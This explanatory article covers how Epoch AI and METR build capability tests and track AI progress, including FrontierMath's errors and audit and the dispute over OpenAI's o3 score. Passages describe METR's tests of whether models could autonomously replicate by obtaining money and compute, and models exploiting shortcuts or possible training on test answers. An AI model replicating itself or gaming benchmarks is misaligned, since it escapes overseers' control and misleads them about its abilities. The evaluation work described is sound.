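# AI forecasting groups that build their own capability tests: Epoch AI, METR and the measurement of AI progress

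## How Epoch AI and METR came to build the tests whose trends they track

Epoch AI and METR are nonprofit research organisations that measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and publish charts showing how the results change over time. Epoch AI gathers data on what goes into AI, such as computing power, chips and investment, and on what comes out, and uses the data to forecast how AI will develop. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests AI agents, which are models with access to software tools that let them work through a task in many steps. Its stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents.

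The basic tool of both groups is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. A model that correctly answers 150 of a benchmark's 200 science questions scores 75%. Someone also has to decide which tools the model may use, how to word the instructions, and how much time and money to allow. The whole process, including these choices, is called capability evaluation.

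Epoch AI started as a forecasting group and later began building tests, while METR started by building tests and later began drawing trends from the results. Each now produces measurements and also forecasts, or interprets, the trend in them. A forecaster who depends on the data has a strong reason to make it good and, having produced it, knows its faults. But the same forecaster also picks the tasks, the models and the method of fitting a trend line, and may already have published an opinion about where the trend is going. The central question about both organisations is how much this arrangement improves the data and how much it puts their neutrality at risk.

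### Why existing scores served forecasters badly

METR researcher David Rein described the usual life of a benchmark in *47 – David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. Models do badly at first. Scores climb as developers improve the models, until they reach 100% or a slightly lower ceiling where the remaining failures come from errors in the test. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. By 2026 even that estimate seemed too long. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, its researcher Anson Ho said that most benchmarks now last months, and very good ones perhaps a year or two.

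In mathematics, for example, Epoch AI's data show that the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. GSM8K could measure little further improvement, while the mock AIME was still so hard that it barely measured any ability. Twenty-nine months later, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME, which left little room for improvement on that test too. Anyone who wanted a single trend line across those years had to combine tests like these and estimate by eye how much harder each was than the last. Rein complained that people did this and that their answers depended on what they already believed.

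Beth Barnes, METR's founder, blamed the way people build benchmarks. She told Filan (2024), in *34 – AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that test builders favour questions they can scrape off the internet or pay people to label quickly, and that models tend to master those questions before they can do the real work. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a statistical comparison of benchmarks, found that age and the number of test questions had the most consistent links with saturation. Models have had more time to catch up with older tests. Keeping a test private showed no reliable link with saturation. The comparison is correlational, so secrecy might still help a particular benchmark, but the result gives little support to the idea that builders can stop saturation by hiding the questions.

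Forecasters also had to take many scores on trust. When Epoch AI (2024) opened its Benchmarking Hub, a public site of test results, one reason it gave was that the field often relied on AI companies' claims about their own models. Epoch AI later compared developers' reported results on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it checked. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so this comparison could miss an exaggeration of a few percentage points, but not a large one.

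The better-documented problem is that two honest testers can run the same benchmark differently. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) uses two well-known multiple-choice tests as examples. In the format researchers first used for language models on ARC, a science test, the tester gives the model only the question and compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In the original format of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the tester also gives the model four lettered options, and the model has to produce the right letter. Other researchers have since run the tests in other formats, and nobody can reliably compare their scores unless they disclose the format they used.

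Newer tests have more of these details that can vary. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from December 2025, found room for choice at every stage of a test run. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, The Decoder's press account of that post, gives the example of GPQA Diamond, for which standard software packages use different instructions and different settings for how random the model's answers are. The computers used to run a test can also affect scores. When engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a test of computer tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0, their scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of faults in the computing set-up, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

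A buyer choosing between two current models can tolerate a few points of noise in their scores. But measuring a trend over several years requires testing old and new models with the same procedure. A company launching a product has little reason to retest its rivals' models from four years earlier, so that work fell to those who wanted to track the trend.

### The logistic curve and the doubling time

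A quantity is forecastable if people define and measure it consistently enough to score a prediction about it later. A predicted percentage on a specific test with a specific budget meets that standard, while "AI will be much better at mathematics by 2028" does not. But percentages can be a misleading measure of progress. If scores follow a logistic curve, the same gain in ability changes the percentage less near 0% or 100% than in the middle.

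The logistic curve is the S-shaped function 1/(1+e^-x). It converts x, a model's ability minus a task's difficulty, into a chance of success. The chance is 50% at x=0, where ability and difficulty match, 88% at x=2 and 98% at x=4. Both steps add the same amount of ability, but the first raises the expected score by 38 percentage points and the second by only 10. A third step, to x=6, adds less than two points. On a 100-question test, luck commonly moves a score near 98% by a point or so in either direction, so the tester could easily miss the third step. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, with a 2% chance at x=-4. GPT-4's 1% on the mock AIME therefore gave little indication of how much more ability it needed.

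The percentage can therefore stall, jump and stall again while progress holds steady. A straight line through the middle of the curve soon passes 100%. Both groups dealt with this by using the logistic curve to convert scores to an underlying scale that has no ceiling. Epoch AI estimates abilities and difficulties from many benchmarks at once. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

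A quantity without a ceiling can grow exponentially, and doubling time is a natural measure of that growth. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, if a model can do one-hour tasks today, its successors would be able to do two-hour tasks in seven months, four-hour tasks in 14 and eight-hour tasks in 21. After t months, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(t/7).

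If METR's measurements were all wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which AI reaches a given level would move by only about two years, as METR pointed out, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it compounds. METR was fairly confident of a range from one to four doublings a year. Growth from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks requires 5.3 doublings, which would take more than five years at the slow end of the range and 16 months at the fast end.

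### Epoch AI: from training compute to benchmarks

Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who in 2021 began to collect data on hundreds of machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they thought the industry needed more rigour "in place of the hype and vibes". Their first well-known product was a 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which tracked the training compute of more than 100 models, meaning the amount of calculation used to produce each one.

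Epoch AI dates from April 2022. Its launch statement, *Announcing Epoch*, names seven founders: Jaime Sevilla as director, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They wanted to clarify when and how AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and to help build "a field of AI forecasting". They planned to gather data on trends, extrapolate them and build quantitative models that used them as inputs, but they did not plan to test AI systems.

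Training compute suited this programme well because it has no maximum and researchers can estimate it from a developer's publications without running the model. But compute is only an input. To learn how models' abilities changed as compute grew, Epoch AI needed to measure those abilities, and by 2024 it had decided to make its own measurements. It built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, and on 27 November 2024 it launched the Benchmarking Hub, at first with only two tests, GPQA Diamond and the hardest questions from a collection of school competition mathematics. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the criterion for taking on a benchmark was whether it would improve the public's understanding of AI's trajectory.

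Most of Epoch AI's listed funding has come from one donor, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations of $70,000 and above, begins with the donor's grant of $1.96 million in June 2022. By the end of that year Epoch AI had a staff of 13. Further grants followed nearly every year, up to $22.7 million in October 2026. The grants total about $47.8 million, over 95% of the value of the listed donations that carry an amount. Open Philanthropy was also a close collaborator at the launch and employed one of Epoch AI's two named advisers. The concentration of Epoch AI's grant money deserves at least as much attention as its dealings with AI companies, which are the usual focus when people discuss its independence.

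Epoch AI also has commercial ties. Its list of engagements includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as government bodies and investment firms, and it holds some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. It responds by disclosing these ties and declaring itself neutral. It makes no policy recommendations, takes no position on whether AI progress is good, and considers whether each proposed partnership would leave it with editorial control over what it publishes. The later careers of its founders give some support to the claim that views within the organisation are mixed. Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, while Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating human work. It is hard to find a single agenda behind both moves, although the second took people from measuring AI progress to a business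 that depends on it.

### METR: from dangerous autonomy to a trend line

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit concerned with keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions. Barnes ran it, with advice from ARC's head, Paul Christiano, and from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Before running ARC Evals, Barnes had worked at OpenAI and, earlier, with DeepMind's chief scientist on "scaling laws for forecasting deep learning progress", according to METR's *Beth Barnes*.

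ARC Evals' early tests had the narrower aim of finding out whether a model could replicate autonomously, meaning that it could keep running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of itself. The testers gave the model a task and some tools and repeatedly prompted it for its next action. They carried out the safe actions and simulated the rest. If the model wrote an email to a stranger, a researcher received it and replied in the stranger's place. When the model got stuck, the testers adjusted the instructions and tried again.

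The project tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in this way, but the tests had less authority than outsiders supposed. METR clarified in 2024 that they were informal pilots and should not be regarded as audits. The testers worked under confidentiality agreements. They could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never saw the version that OpenAI released.

By the end of 2023 the team had become a standalone nonprofit and taken the name METR. That December, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) reported tests of four simple agents on 12 tasks relevant to replication. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks. This was reassuring about the models of the day, but Kinniment and colleagues did not think it gave good assurance about the next generation, for instance models with 100 times the effective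 compute. A dozen tasks of uneven difficulty can show that a model fails, but not by how much or how soon a successor might pass.

METR's later work can be read as an attempt to close that gap. In her 2024 interview with Filan, Barnes described moving from a feared event to the activities it would require, then to tasks practical to run many times, and finally to something METR could use to extrapolate to the next generation of models. That October, a large grant allowed METR to work on a bigger scale. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at the nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND, of which about $17 million went to METR. Foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute have since supported METR too. METR accepts no money from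 AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models.

The grant announcement still described the task as evaluating dangerous capabilities. In a talk the same month, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) said that forecasting required evenly spaced marks on the vertical axis. She wanted a smoothly rising score that would show how big the latest jump was and how many more jumps of that size remained before a danger threshold.

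METR published its answer, the time horizon, in March 2025 and presented it as a way of "making benchmarks more useful for forecasting". The same announcement forecast that, if the trend held to the end of the decade, AI systems would carry out month-long projects on their own. Most of METR's staff had worked on the project. When Filan asked later that year whether the point was to predict the future or to measure current AI capabilities, Rein said that METR was trying to do both to some extent, and that good forecasts were really hard.

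### What the measurer decides

In her October 2024 talk, Barnes was unusually frank about what it involves to both build the tests and track their trends. She showed two graphs comparing AI agents with human experts on the same kind of research tasks. One, which she said she would use to make an audience "as non-scared as possible", showed an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet working in a single long run. The humans started slowly and pulled ahead, while the model levelled off. For the graph she would use to frighten people, METR took a newer version of the model, split its eight hours into half-hour attempts and counted only the best one. The model did much better, and its score kept rising with more attempts.

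Both graphs were accurate. Barnes thought the best-of-many method was fair for work where failed attempts do no harm and success is easy to check, but doubtful for most other work. Because METR had run the tests itself, she could say which choice made the difference and roughly how much. A forecaster working from published scores could not have known this, but the audience, too, saw both graphs only because Barnes chose to show them.

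Epoch AI and METR check each other less than two unconnected groups would. Epoch AI lists a 2025 engagement with METR to build a software engineering benchmark, and the two groups later jointly developed MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks. One of Epoch AI's first publications explained a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. When the two groups' trends agree, part of the agreement may come from shared methods and assumptions.

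## FrontierMath: building, correcting and replacing a mathematics test

By late 2024 the leading AI models scored above 90% on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of school competition problems. Epoch AI wanted a mathematics test that would stay useful for longer, and OpenAI paid for one. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, including professors, writers of International Mathematical Olympiad questions and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented the test that November. Within two years models had solved nearly all of its problems, and an audit had found errors in two-fifths of them. The test's history is an unusually detailed record of how a builder's mistakes affect a trend.

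### How the problems work

Each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have seen the answer in its training data. A program had to be able to check the answer, which could be something such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. The problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. To ensure this, the authors asked for very large numbers or complicated objects. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and possible shortcuts.

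One of the sample problems that Besiroglu and colleagues released asks for a polynomial of degree 19, an expression in x whose highest power is x^19. For any such polynomial p, plotting every pair (x, y) for which p(x) = p(y) always gives the straight line x = y and usually one other curve. The solver has to find a polynomial for which the plot has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. A few extra conditions leave only one such polynomial, and the answer is its value at x = 19, a 25-digit number. The polynomial comes from a family that Pafnuty Chebyshev studied in the nineteenth century, and its plot of p(x) = p(y) consists of a line and nine ellipses.

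The design protects well against blind guesses, since nobody could guess 25 digits by chance, but less well against educated ones. A full solution needs a proof that no other polynomial fits, but the grading program checks only the number. A solver who remembers Chebyshev's polynomials can try one, see that it meets the conditions and get the point without the proof.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current test procedure. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. It scores one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. It has a budget of one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. No expert has to read the model's work, so Epoch AI can test each new model on hundreds of very hard problems.

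The first 300 problems form Tiers 1 to 3. Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad mathematics, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that people meet early in a doctorate. In 2025, as models that reason before answering got better at these problems, Epoch AI added the 50 problems of Tier 4. Most of their authors were professors or postdoctoral researchers. Each spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question that a program could grade.

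### From under 2% to saturation

In November 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues ran FrontierMath on six leading models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All six scored below 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had looked at some of the research-level problems, thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest ones.

Tier 4 opened in July 2025 with a top score of about 5%. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), all models together had solved only three of its problems, and had relied on correct assumptions without justifying them. Epoch AI wrote on its sample problems page at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

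Three months later OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put its score on Tiers 1 to 3 at 50%. Epoch AI then corrected the test. On the revised Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI reported the last figure itself, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounded it to 98%. The score equals 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

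That month, 14 months after Tier 4's launch, Epoch AI declared it saturated because Astra had solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Counting every problem solved at least once gives a total that is easier to raise than a score from a single run, because more attempts can raise it even if no model improves. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored 13% in each of two runs but solved partly different problems, so its combined total was 17%. In this case the two measures agree, because Astra's single score is also close to the maximum.

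The grader ignores how a model reaches its answer, so models can get credit for solutions that skip the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, which let it skip much of that work. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Early scores therefore probably overstated how much of the intended mathematics the models could do.

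### The 2026 audit

When Epoch AI built the test, it had a second set of reviewers check a random sample of problems. They found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate that Besiroglu and colleagues compared with that of the image benchmark ImageNet. The later audit found errors about eight times as often. The reviewers probably missed some errors, since bad luck in the sampling can't plausibly explain the difference. At the later rate, 20 problems picked at random would contain about eight faulty ones. Checking a problem that takes a specialist days to solve is a lot of work, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily repeat the author's mistake.

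OpenAI prompted a wider check when it noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位. Epoch AI used the models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to screen for faults, and mathematicians then reviewed the problems. In a notice of 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that the screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the set. By the time it released version 2 on 12 June, the figure had risen to 42%. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems and dropped five in Tiers 1 to 3, and had corrected 12 and dropped seven in Tier 4. This left 43 problems in Tier 4 and 338 in total.

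*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the release by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that scores rose for all the models while their order stayed much the same. Incorrect reference answers explain this pattern, because every model that solves an affected problem correctly gets zero for it. Those models all lose points, but the better ones usually stay ahead.

GPT-5.5's reported Tier 4 score rose from 35% on version 1 to 73% on version 2, but the audit may not explain the whole rise. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems. Dropping the seven bad problems would lift it to 17 of 41, or 41%. Even if the model had then solved all 12 corrected problems as well, it would have reached 29 of 41, or 71%, slightly below the reported score. Digital Applied took the 73% figure from a secondary leaderboard that gave a margin of about seven points either way, so some of the increase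 may come from luck or from different test settings.

### What the errors did to the trend

Even so, the correction was as large as the progress that forecasters were trying to measure. The inverse of the logistic curve, ln(p/(1-p)), converts a score p back into ability. On that scale, the correction moved GPT-5.5 by about 1.6 units, although the model had not changed. The record on version 1 rose by 1.4 units between October 2025 and March 2026, from 13% to 38%. Anyone who combines version 1 scores from before June 2026 with version 2 scores from after it will see a jump, a good part of which comes from correcting the test.

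The errors also changed the shape of the trend. If models get no points on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on version 1 of Tier 4 was about 62%, because only 31 of its 50 problems were sound. This had little effect on low scores, since a model that could solve 3% of sound problems would score about 2%. But a model that could solve all of them would have stalled at 62%, and a forecaster fitting a curve to the scores would have mistaken the effect of the faulty problems for a slowdown in progress. A prediction that some model would pass 80% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026 would probably have failed on version 1, but on version 2 a model passed 80% months before that date.

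This problem affected Epoch AI's own analysis. In October 2025 its researcher Greg Burnham estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the day, according to *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject. Models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once, and the audit later left 58% unchanged. Those two numbers are close partly by coincidence, because a model can occasionally match a faulty answer. But Burnham's estimate assumed that the remaining problems were too hard for the models, when many of them were wrong. Epoch AI had built the test but was not yet aware of its main defect.

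The series had already had smaller breaks. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it, and reran only a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had saved. The other was in the problem's wording, and Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10%. It also corrected a public sample problem after noticing that several models had correctly answered the misprinted version.

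Epoch AI could make these repairs because it had run the tests itself. Its later audit covered the whole set, which matters because a developer has strong reason to point out errors that lower its models' scores and little reason to report errors that raise them. A corrected test's usefulness for tracking trends, though, depends on how many older models someone reruns on it. Forecasters therefore have to specify the version of the test as well as the budget.

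### Open Problems: tests without known answers

Before the audit, Epoch AI had already started on a test that could go beyond what its authors know. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The pilot launched with 14 of them in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's launch statement, *FrontierMath*, and there were 50 by the end of July.

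Epoch AI looks for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so that it can grade answers nobody yet knows. Each problem comes with its own checking program, called a verifier. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and -1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can quickly check a proposed grid, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all.

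An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, places each problem in one of four classes. A "Moderately Interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have tried and failed to solve it. The higher classes are "Solid Result", "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough". A Breakthrough would be a candidate for the best result of the year in all of mathematics. According to its *About FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI runs each leading model four times on every problem. Once a verifier has accepted a solution and a mathematician has confirmed it, Epoch AI adds one to the count and retires the problem. It does not give individual models a percentage score.

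Verifiers can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, and it hopes the share is below 40%. The highest possible score on 50 problems would then be between 30 and 45. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution, and it later removed another because a small enough counterexample might not exist.

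The count of problems solved by AI has so far depended heavily on judgement. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported in March 2026 that AI had solved a problem submitted by the mathematician Will Brian, a conjecture he had published with Paul Larson in 2019 and attempted several times since. Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. In July Epoch AI removed the problem, having decided in hindsight that it did not meet the minimum standard of interest. It had already withdrawn another problem that AI had produced a solution to, because it judged that no solution would be publishable in its own right.

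Both decisions may well be right. But Epoch AI had presented the list as a way to fix the importance of each problem in advance, so that nobody could change the standard later, and it downgraded these problems after AI had solved them, which lowered the count of AI successes.

In August, researchers working with AI found a polynomial with a pattern of symmetry called the Mathieu group M23, a problem in the "Major Advance" class. One of them said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions, and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with solving the Hadamard matrix problem, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. On 16 September it introduced a new label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. It relabelled several problems and advised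 anyone who needed a simple split to count these as AI solutions. The new rule describes the work better, but it changes the total after the fact, which makes any earlier forecast of "problems solved by AI" hard to score.

### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 open conjectures

Bloom keeps a website that lists 1,217 problems left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. AI companies and hobbyists have announced AI solutions to some, but they rarely say how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much a human helped. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set out to measure the success rate under fixed conditions. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting. He required that each be one whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

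The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It can prove the conjecture or disprove it, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. This method covers far more of mathematics than a verifier can, because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than a particular object. The drawback is that formalising a proof takes extra work, so a model could find the right argument and still score nothing. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about points at equal distances, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used.

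Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

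The budget makes a large difference. In further attempts with more money and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more problems, bringing its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. One of the three, from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra proved him wrong. Astra also did this during the official run, but that solution cost $405, which exceeded the intended budget. The testers had started the run before OpenAI published Astra's prices, so they used an older model's prices and allowed Astra nearly twice the intended budget. They later recalculated every cost and excluded the solution from the score.

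By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### Whether a count of solved problems escapes saturation

Open Problems is a list of 68 problems, so it can run out like any other test, and a quarter of them were solved within two months of its launch. The difficulty of the remaining problems has no planned upper limit, so the list may last much longer than Tier 4 did, but its design doesn't guarantee that. Epoch AI can extend the list by adding new problems as old ones are solved. The number solved can then rise without limit, but how fast it rises will depend partly on how many problems Epoch AI adds and how hard they are.

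The count also mixes ability with effort. If a company spends ten times as much on the problems next year, the total will probably rise even with the same model. The official Erdős score avoids most of this problem because it fixes the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. That makes it better to forecast, although lower prices would let a model do more work for the same $300. For now the test is too hard to separate most of the models, since four of the five scored zero.

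Comparisons over time will get harder as solutions enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI proposes leaving out every problem solved before a new model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This works for two new models with the same cut-off date, but it works badly for comparing new models with old ones, because the remaining problems are those that no earlier model had solved. Astra would score zero on them, so its successor could not score lower.

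## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and the o3 score

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, its paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI's role became public on 20 December, the day the company announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2%. OpenAI had commissioned the test, owned the problems and had access to the answers.

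### How the arrangement became public

The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming OpenAI in public. Epoch AI asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. On 20 December, Epoch AI added a sentence to the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

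In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises the complaint. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

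Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had not seen a holdout set, meaning problems that a tester withholds from a developer to check its claimed score.

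On 19 January Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, corrected that last point. The holdout set did not exist yet, so nobody could have used it to check the score OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 itself.

Epoch AI set out the full terms on 23 January. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see every problem and solution except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before reaching this deal, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

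The same statement weakened Besiroglu's explanation. The contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch AI admitted in June 2025 that it had told only those who asked. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI publicly, but not why it left many contributors uninformed.

### The later test of o3

Epoch AI published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the score was close to 10%. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, did better, with o4-mini scoring between 15% and 19%.

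Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's December test, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used more computing power on each problem, or a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. OpenAI had also used a 180-problem version of FrontierMath dated 26 November 2024, while Epoch AI used a later version with 290 problems.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of the original 180 problems is 45. If the later version kept nearly all of the 180, a model that could solve those 45 would have scored about 15% on the 290, even if it failed every problem Epoch AI added.

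Extra computing power or repeated attempts could explain more of the gap between OpenAI's 25% score for o3 and Epoch AI's result. OpenAI's launch chart had shown two bars for o3, at about 7% and 25%, with no explanation of what the higher bar represented. Epoch AI's result was close to the lower bar.

The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, had tested o3 before its release. According to *Nobody's Perfect*, a press report on the discrepancy, the foundation found that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The foundation also found that the released model did significantly worse on its puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI's explanation was that it had tuned the released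 o3 for speed, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

It is therefore plausible that an early version of o3 scored 25% with a large computing budget. Epoch AI tested a different model, so its result does not confirm or refute the December score, and the evidence for that score is still OpenAI's own report.

The choice of score makes a big difference to a trend line. On the logistic scale, the rise from 2% to 25% is 2.8 units of ability, while the rise from 2% to 10% is 1.7. A forecaster who used the December figure of 25% would have recorded about 65% more progress, four months earlier. Epoch AI's ability to run its own test was valuable because the score it published was less than half the one its client, OpenAI, had advertised.

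### Training on the answers

The most serious suspicion was that o3's training data had included the answers. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this in statements that bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, collected in a timeline of the dispute. He said that OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath, on anything derived from it, or on any data targeting it. He also said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems for testing long after it had fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce.

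The date of the problem set is consistent with his account. OpenAI used a version from 26 November, just 24 days before the announcement, although it could have received some of the problems earlier. The April result is better evidence, at least for the o3 that OpenAI released. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in that test, so a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10%.

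In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer disputed Glazer's argument that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. He argued that in a contest to dominate a market, a lie only has to last until the company has an unbeatable lead. He also thought the planned holdout set was a sham, because OpenAI would own the 50 problem statements and could read them. It could then pay other mathematicians to solve them, or pay the original authors for their solutions, which rival companies would have no opportunity to do.

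Romer was right that this was a weak safeguard. Withholding the answers from a developer that has the questions makes cheating harder but does not prevent it. He also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch AI make an objective assessment of o3. Epoch AI did test o3 three months later, though not the version that OpenAI had announced.

Epoch AI used a stronger safeguard for Tier 4. OpenAI commissioned this set too, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, but Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems. It has since compared how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on those whose solutions it doesn't.

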